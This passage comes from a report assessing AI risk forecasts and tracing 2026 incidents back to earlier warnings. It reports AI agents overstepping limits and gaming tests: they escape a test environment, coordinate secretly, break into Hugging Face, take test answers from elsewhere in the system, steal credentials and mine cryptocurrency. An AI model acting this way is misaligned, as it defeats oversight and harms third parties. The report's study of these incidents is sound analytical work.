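Warnings about physical attacks have so far been less accurate. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The UCL delegates put driverless vehicles among their six most worrying threats, though the organisers expected an attacker to need more technical skill than an ordinary driver. Terrorists still find it easier to drive a vehicle themselves, as did the man who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025.

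Drones have become far more important in war, but people still control most of them. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in lorries, its president said each drone had its own operator. Brundage and colleagues worried that autonomy would let one person do the work of many, and that part of their warning remains untested. The UCL ranking runs to 2034, so the delegates may still be right about vehicles. So far, both groups seem to have focused too much on what a robot could do and too little on whether an attacker had a cheaper way to do the same thing.

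### What the groups left out

Brundage and colleagues excluded AI agents that cause harm on their own. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with it, to undermine someone else's security. The UCL organisers likewise treated AI as a criminal's tool, target or cover story. Both groups left out autonomous harm because of how they set their scope, not because nobody thought of it, but a minister who read only these two lists would have had no warning of that risk.

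British officials did much better here. They described agents that take over data and computing power to reach a goal, and evaluators who no longer trust their own tests. In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent in training had begun to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A few months later, an agent published an attack on a software developer, and Singapore's foresight team discussed the incident at one of its Monday meetings.

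The officials expected misbehaving agents in the late 2020s and untrustworthy tests close to 2030, and both dates were too late. A department that took 2028 as its deadline would have expected about five years to prepare for the agents, but the first signs appeared after about two. For a government, this error is more serious than expecting AI hacking too soon, because preparing too late can make the warning useless, while starting early wastes some money.

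The officials succeeded partly because their scenarios were so varied. As with Global Trends, a set this varied is likely to contain something that resembles events. In another of the five, "AI disappoints", systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030. That was already badly out of date by July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

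Their companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is even harder to score, although its deadline has passed. It warns that synthetic media "risks eroding democratic engagement and public trust". A poll showing falling trust would not prove that synthetic media had caused the fall, and stable trust would not refute a claim about risk.

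In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a new set of five scenarios. It said departments had used the old set widely. Replacing that set less than halfway to 2030 was sensible, given how fast AI has changed. Officials would learn more if they also scored the accuracy of each claim in the old scenarios and published the results.

None of the three lists includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Such dependence involves no attacker, so it fell outside the scope of the first two groups. The British officials had a much broader scope and still missed it. They did name overreliance, but they meant that societies might come to depend on AI systems they could not remove.

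### A Delphi study that could be scored in 2030

Saeri and colleagues ran a much larger exercise in late 2025. In it, 272 experts completed three rounds of a Delphi study, giving both ratings and reasons. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, policymakers, risk managers from large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

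The experts rated 24 risk categories from an earlier review rather than searching for new risks. The review had sorted most of the 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks into these categories. For each category in their own field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between late 2025 and late 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations take "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

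These five categories had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
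| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the five means little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05. Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 categories. Even with pragmatic measures, it put the chance at 5% or more for all 24. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, but thought general-purpose AI developers and governments had the most responsibility to act.

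When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one category. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth in this vote but 20th by severity. The rankings may differ because experts outside the field were reacting to recent news, or because the severity scale undervalues harms that affect one person at a time, as the UCL grid did.

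The probabilities are much higher than many readers will expect. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what the experts believe, and acknowledge that biases may have inflated them. They also warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories also overlap, so a biological weapon made with AI could count under both of the first two.

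The two thresholds, $100 billion in losses and 1 million deaths, also differ greatly in severity. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess regulations. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the other threshold. An expert thinking about money could reasonably give a far higher probability than one thinking about deaths, even if they agreed about the future.

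Unlike the three older lists, though, the study has a deadline, numerical thresholds and public data, so other researchers can score it even if Saeri and colleagues never do. They could begin with the Brier score, on which lower is better. If none of the five risks in the table causes a catastrophe, the panel's business-as-usual forecasts will score 0.033, and a sceptic who gave each risk a 1% chance will score 0.0001. If only the weapons and cyberattacks risk causes one, the panel will score 0.15 and the sceptic 0.20. A single event would therefore reverse the result, so the top level of the scale is a poor test of the panel's skill.

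The lower levels would provide more evidence, because smaller harms happen more often. The ranked probability score is a suitable measure because it extends the Brier score to ordered categories and penalises a forecast more the further it was from the right level. Scorers would first have to fix a gap in the scale. In the authors' summary, "severe" losses run from $100 million to $10 billion and catastrophic ones start above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

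They would also have to decide which of the two scenarios had come about. Governments will almost certainly adopt some new measures by 2030, which rules out a strict reading of business as usual, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the other scenario brief. Scoring rules written now should specify the sources for deaths and losses, how much of a harm AI must have caused for it to count, and which measures would qualify as pragmatic. Judges who were not on the panel could then apply the rules every year and have some results well before 2030.

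## Numerical forecasts of AI progress and AI harm

Some numerical forecasts about AI can already be checked against what happened. The largest scored set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

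### What forecasters expected in 2022

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
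| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But all four errors came from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The timing was also unlucky, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

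Participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. The median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Participants also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. On the AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do), predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts.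 As with the conflict models, average accuracy was good despite failure on the few questions where something important changed. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal but still did not beat the trend rule.

To learn whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust, the institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. On this evidence, a government cannot settle the argument about extinction by asking whoever did best on short-range questions.

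An earlier experiment had raised similar doubts about superforecasters. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the crowd on the platform Metaculus were the best calibrated.

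### Closer forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of AI's progress during 2025 were much more accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked 421 people's answers to a survey that the AI Digest ran around the start of that year.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
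| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

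The 20-point error on Cybench matters most for a government worried about hacking. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test for fear of scrutiny. Respondents therefore had to guess both what models could do and what companies would disclose.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

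Respondents also had advantages over the 2022 participants. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and most had worked in AI or studied it. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to dismiss rapid progress. But they were no more accurate on the benchmarks than respondents who expected this later.

On risk, the survey's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give useful help with such weapons to people with only basic training. All three ratings rose. The three forecasts together have a Brier score of about 0.26, roughly what someone would get by answering 50% each time. A fourth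 question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

These ratings describe what a model might help someone do, not how many attacks occur, so even the survey's risk questions were mostly about capability.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts are easiest to follow from a capability towards a harm in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

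Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study came out in July 2025, so a health ministry that used its forecasts to plan for 2030 would already have been late. A second capability on the list, strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, had probably been reached too.

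A model that gives expert answers may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts from 77 people.

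| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

This time forecasters expected too much of AI. The percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but they are enough to reject the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes in the second group. The result applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

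Superforecasters had been less accurate than experts on the 2022 benchmarks, but here they were the most accurate group. A tendency to expect little change may explain both results, since it makes forecasts more accurate when a new technology disappoints and less accurate when it advances quickly. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices could do laboratory work, despite knowing far more about it than superforecasters. Parry and colleagues caution that a single trial with small groups of forecasters cannot show which kind of expertise is better.

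The risk estimates moved surprisingly little. In the earlier study, experts had said that AI matching top virologists would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. AI had already reached that level when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but people may find a test less alarming once a model has passed it. After forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%.

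Nobody will be able to score these risk estimates directly for a long time. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. Ten years without one would barely help anyone decide which estimate was better, so researchers have to test the steps in between, as Active Site did.

### The continuing expert panel

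The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month, so it can compare forecasts with events much sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which began with 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the public.

The panel has again underestimated AI capabilities. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The error is real but easy to exaggerate because the set was small. As a reader pointed out, it had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five.

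In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

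The panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or greatly helping to, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A single event that was given a 20% chance would not discredit the panel, but its errors on capability have repeatedly been underestimates. Its forecast for AI forecasters also looks too slow. The median expert expected them to beat a superforecaster benchmark in 2030, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the institute announced probable parity in July 2026.

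Most forecasts of AI harm are for dates that have not yet passed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

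Both groups gave at most a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. This is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Its experts gave a 21% chance that AI-related weapons and cyberattacks alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. Their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50, so their event should be much less likely. The Delphi experts may have added up losses over five years while the panel considered a single event, or they may disagree with the panel about the risk.

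Definitions matter even more for the worst outcomes. The panel's experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century, counting only events in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. There is no track record yet for judging which figure is closer.

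Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. The median expert in one survey gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a company preparing for government intervention would still have wanted warning of it.

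### Why harm is harder to forecast

A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a published history of scores, so a forecaster can extend the trend. Harm depends on several further steps. For a deliberate attack, they can be written as a product:

P(recorded harm) = P(capability) × P(access) × P(intent) × P(defences fail) × P(recorded)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster gets the first one exactly right but doubles the true value of each of the other four, the final estimate will be 16 times too high. Errors can also cancel out. Someone who underrates AI's knowledge of virology and overrates how much it helps novices could still arrive at a sensible estimate of risk, but correcting only one of those errors would make the estimate wrong.

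Access includes being able to use what a model provides in practice. The novices in Active Site's trial had materials, equipment and models without some of the usual safeguards, but very few succeeded. An attacker might have more skill or time, but would also have to obtain the materials and get around the safeguards.

Forecasters have little data for extrapolating how many people will want to use AI to cause harm. A benchmark can test whether a model could plan a cyberattack, but the number of people who want to carry one out depends on politics, money and the risk of arrest. Accidents need no hostile intent, so to predict them forecasters have to judge where companies will use AI and how closely they will supervise it.

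Defences can change the risk as much as capability does. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, a forecaster would still have to predict what legislators and companies will do, and a frightening forecast might prompt them to act.

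Forecasts of harm can be scored only against the harm that people report. The panel forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These are good, resolvable questions, but the total also rises when more victims come forward, and it includes frauds that would have happened without AI. Even a correct forecast would therefore not show how much of the loss AI had caused.

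The results for 2025 fit this account, although they involve few questions. Respondents' 80% intervals contained the true value 70% to 87% of the time on benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue, which depends on how many customers find AI useful. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects so that forecasters have better trends to extend. For harm, that would mean regularly counting incidents and near misses using consistent definitions.

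### How far forecasts still move

Even specialists who publish detailed models keep making large revisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75%. Unlike the panel's experts, the AI Futures Project had expected faster progress than occurred.

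Their forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved.

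Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their sharpest revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the revision, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

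The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which gives an AI contribution of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 under the same calculation. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and could not firmly explain why their model had failed. Several simpler methods also support an early date, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most of them extend the same recent acceleration.

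*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks other forecasters' published dates for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. They mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had been the most pessimistic and AI experts somewhat less so. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

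Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a ministry cannot rewrite a five-year plan every three months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would at least reveal errors while officials can still respond. A government could also require some safeguards once a model passes a set test, rather than on a forecast date. Evaluators would then have to run the test on every major model before release, because AI passed such a test in virology about five years before most experts expected.

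## Recent AI incidents traced back to earlier warnings

To find risks that no list included, a reviewer has to start from events and search backwards for warnings.

Three events from 2026 involve current AI systems and are publicly well documented. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. All three events concern computer security and became public, so they are a poor guide to slow or hidden harms. Three cases are also far too few to estimate what share of emerging risks a scan detects.

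Hindsight is the main danger in tracing incidents back to earlier warnings. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who knew how an obscure conflict had ended judged that ending more foreseeable than people who did not. People have written about AI for decades, so a determined reader can find a sentence that resembles almost any event. It helps to separate the earliest general warning from the closest precursor, and to ask what a reader could have done with each when it appeared. Even then, a search that starts from incidents leaves out similar warnings that came to nothing.

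### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models left their isolated test environment and attacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems while trying to solve the test. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

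Two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how the agents had cooperated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had shut down the model responsible for most of the activity, so the investigators could not query it and relied on the agents' written reasoning to infer their motives.

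The computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned of this kind of event in 2008, 18 years before it happened. He wrote that even a chess-playing robot, if built without special precautions, would "try to break into other machines". But he gave no date, and his warning applied to almost any capable AI system. The British government's 2023 scenarios, which included agents that seize data and computing power, came closer to the event but were no more specific about where to look.

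The closest public precursor was an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2024, 22 months before the break-in. OpenAI had given its o1 model a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start, and the model obtained the answer from elsewhere in the test system. The company and type of test were the same as in the later break-in, and the behaviour was much the same. The incident also pointed to a likely trigger, a task that the model could not complete as intended. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a commenter cites METR's estimate that 30–40% of the programs in the 2026 test could not be beaten in the intended way.

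Another commenter there wrote that the event had been predicted "in the macro", but admitted they had not accurately predicted details such as agents recruiting one another. That seems a fair description of the public warnings. A reader of the 2024 report had good reason to expect another model to cheat on a hacking test, but much less reason to expect hundreds of models to cooperate and attack another company.

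OpenAI had firmer warnings of its own. In May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents moving through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

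Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had proved harmless. But a pause was cheap compared with the possible damage. If stopping the test cost $100,000 and would have prevented a $20 million break-in, it would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in was above 0.5%.

Other companies had seen similar behaviour without telling the public. Xbow, which sells AI agents that test clients' security, forgot to switch on its safeguards during a lab test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Xbow described the incident seven months later, in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Security specialists told Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that agents going beyond their test environments was nothing new. Outsiders who relied on published cases would therefore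 have underestimated how common the behaviour was.

### The flaws in PHP

In August 2026 the security firm Calif found two flaws in PHP with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI had funded. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a vulnerable web server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz security team found both independently some weeks later, also with AI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work with PHP's maintainers and security firms to prepare fixes and protections.

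*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) explains that details of two PHP flaws leaked before the planned announcement. British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and the maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. The security firm WatchTowr reported attempts to exploit both flaws that day, but did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised.

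The lead time depends on who received the warning. The maintainers had about two months. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that owners of ordinary websites could not install a fix until 21 October, four days after Amazon recorded the first known attempted attack. But the two months of private work meant a fix was ready within days of that attempt.

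Public warnings of this kind of event became more specific as it approached:

| Date | Public warning or precursor | What a reader could have done |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues describe criminals using AI to find software flaws | Fund defensive research |
| 1 May 2026 | Calif publishes a 21-year-old PHP flaw found with AI | Audit the rest of PHP |
| 22 June 2026 | The Five Eyes intelligence partners warn that AI-powered attacks are months away | Test defences and speed up patching |
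| July 2026 | Researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in WordPress, the website software, which attackers then exploit | Prepare for emergency patches to other web software |
| 27 August 2026 | More than 100 companies warn of AI-enabled attacks within months | Much the same as in June |

The May case, described in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026), was the most useful of these because it identified the language and the method less than six months before the emergency. In the WordPress case, the AI work took just over ten hours and cost about $25, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. Anyone who knew of both cases could have expected more flaws in old web software, though not these particular ones.

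By contrast, the Five Eyes statement, reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, gave a rough date but no target. The August letter was also broad. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names OpenAI among its signatories, and OpenAI probably already knew about the first PHP flaw. A vague public warning may therefore be based on specific evidence that its authors cannot yet publish. Readers cannot tell such a warning from one based on general worry, especially when some signatories also sell security products.

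This is still the most successful of the three cases, because people acted on a general risk by searching for specific examples of it. It resembles the issue-centred scanning that Australia uses for animal diseases. Calif cautioned that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Even so, Calif had used only models that anyone could buy, and a second team found the same flaws within weeks. Attackers could plausibly have found them too, so it would not have been safe to keep the work private much longer.

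### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026 US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and had told the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

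The National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They can both be true if the weakness is serious but hard to exploit, though a bank deciding how quickly to respond would want to know whether that is the case.

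The warning nevertheless included a specific remedy, which was for organisations to move to the US post-quantum standards. These use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. An official who trusts the source of a warning like this can act on it without knowing the flaw.

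Outsiders cannot check the finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, about earlier AI work on cryptography, that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it, but a subtler speed-up may need a formal proof and experts to check that the proof addresses the right claim. Here the companies have published neither an attack nor a proof, so the public must rely on their word and the US government's.

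Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, was the only close public precursor. It described two improved attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

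A good scanner could have flagged the general risk that day, four months before the government's announcement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), was already discussing what would happen if AI became good at breaking codes. He thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing its older cryptography, but he made an exception for the case where AI undermined all the hard problems that new methods rely on. The attack on HAWK makes that exception somewhat more plausible, although the companies say the adopted post-quantum standards are unaffected.

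No public scan could have found the December weaknesses, because they came from models that outsiders could not use and the companies restricted access to the results. The public had a remedy ready only because of an older warning about a different threat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the main public-key cryptography of the time, and governments later began to develop replacements. Strict scoring would give that warning no credit for December, since no quantum computer was involved, but it is still evidence that foresight can help people prepare for events it did not predict.

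### Warnings that stay inside companies

In each case, an AI company or its partners had a specific warning before the public did:

| Event | First private warning | First specific public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | May 2026, inside OpenAI | After the break-in |
| PHP flaws | August 2026, at Calif | October 2026, after a leak |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Date withheld, inside Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 December 2026 |

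Secrecy was justified in the second and third cases, since publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it helps attackers. It is harder to defend in the first case, because OpenAI could have reported in June, without revealing the method, that agents were leaving their test environments. Other companies could then have checked their own tests. Soon after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

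Confidential findings limit what public scanning can detect. Suppose a scan catches 71% of the important developments that leave public traces, the same share as the British health centre. If a third of all important developments remain hidden until the harm occurs, the scan's overall sensitivity falls to 0.71 × 2/3, or 47%. Better analysts cannot find the hidden third from public sources, so a government needs access to the companies' findings, through voluntary briefings or a legal duty to report.

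Voluntary briefings worked for cryptography, at least for the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention briefing any other government in their joint statement. After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. The terms of access also matter. Commenters on LessWrong complained that METR's investigation at OpenAI covered only 7–13 July and that OpenAI could redact the report, although OpenAI let the investigators return twice for more data.

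### What incident records add

Incident records collect cases that have already happened. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts reports from the public, and its editors group news stories about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically. It separates incidents, in which an AI system has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly do so. AI companies also publish reports on criminals and spies they catch misusing their models.

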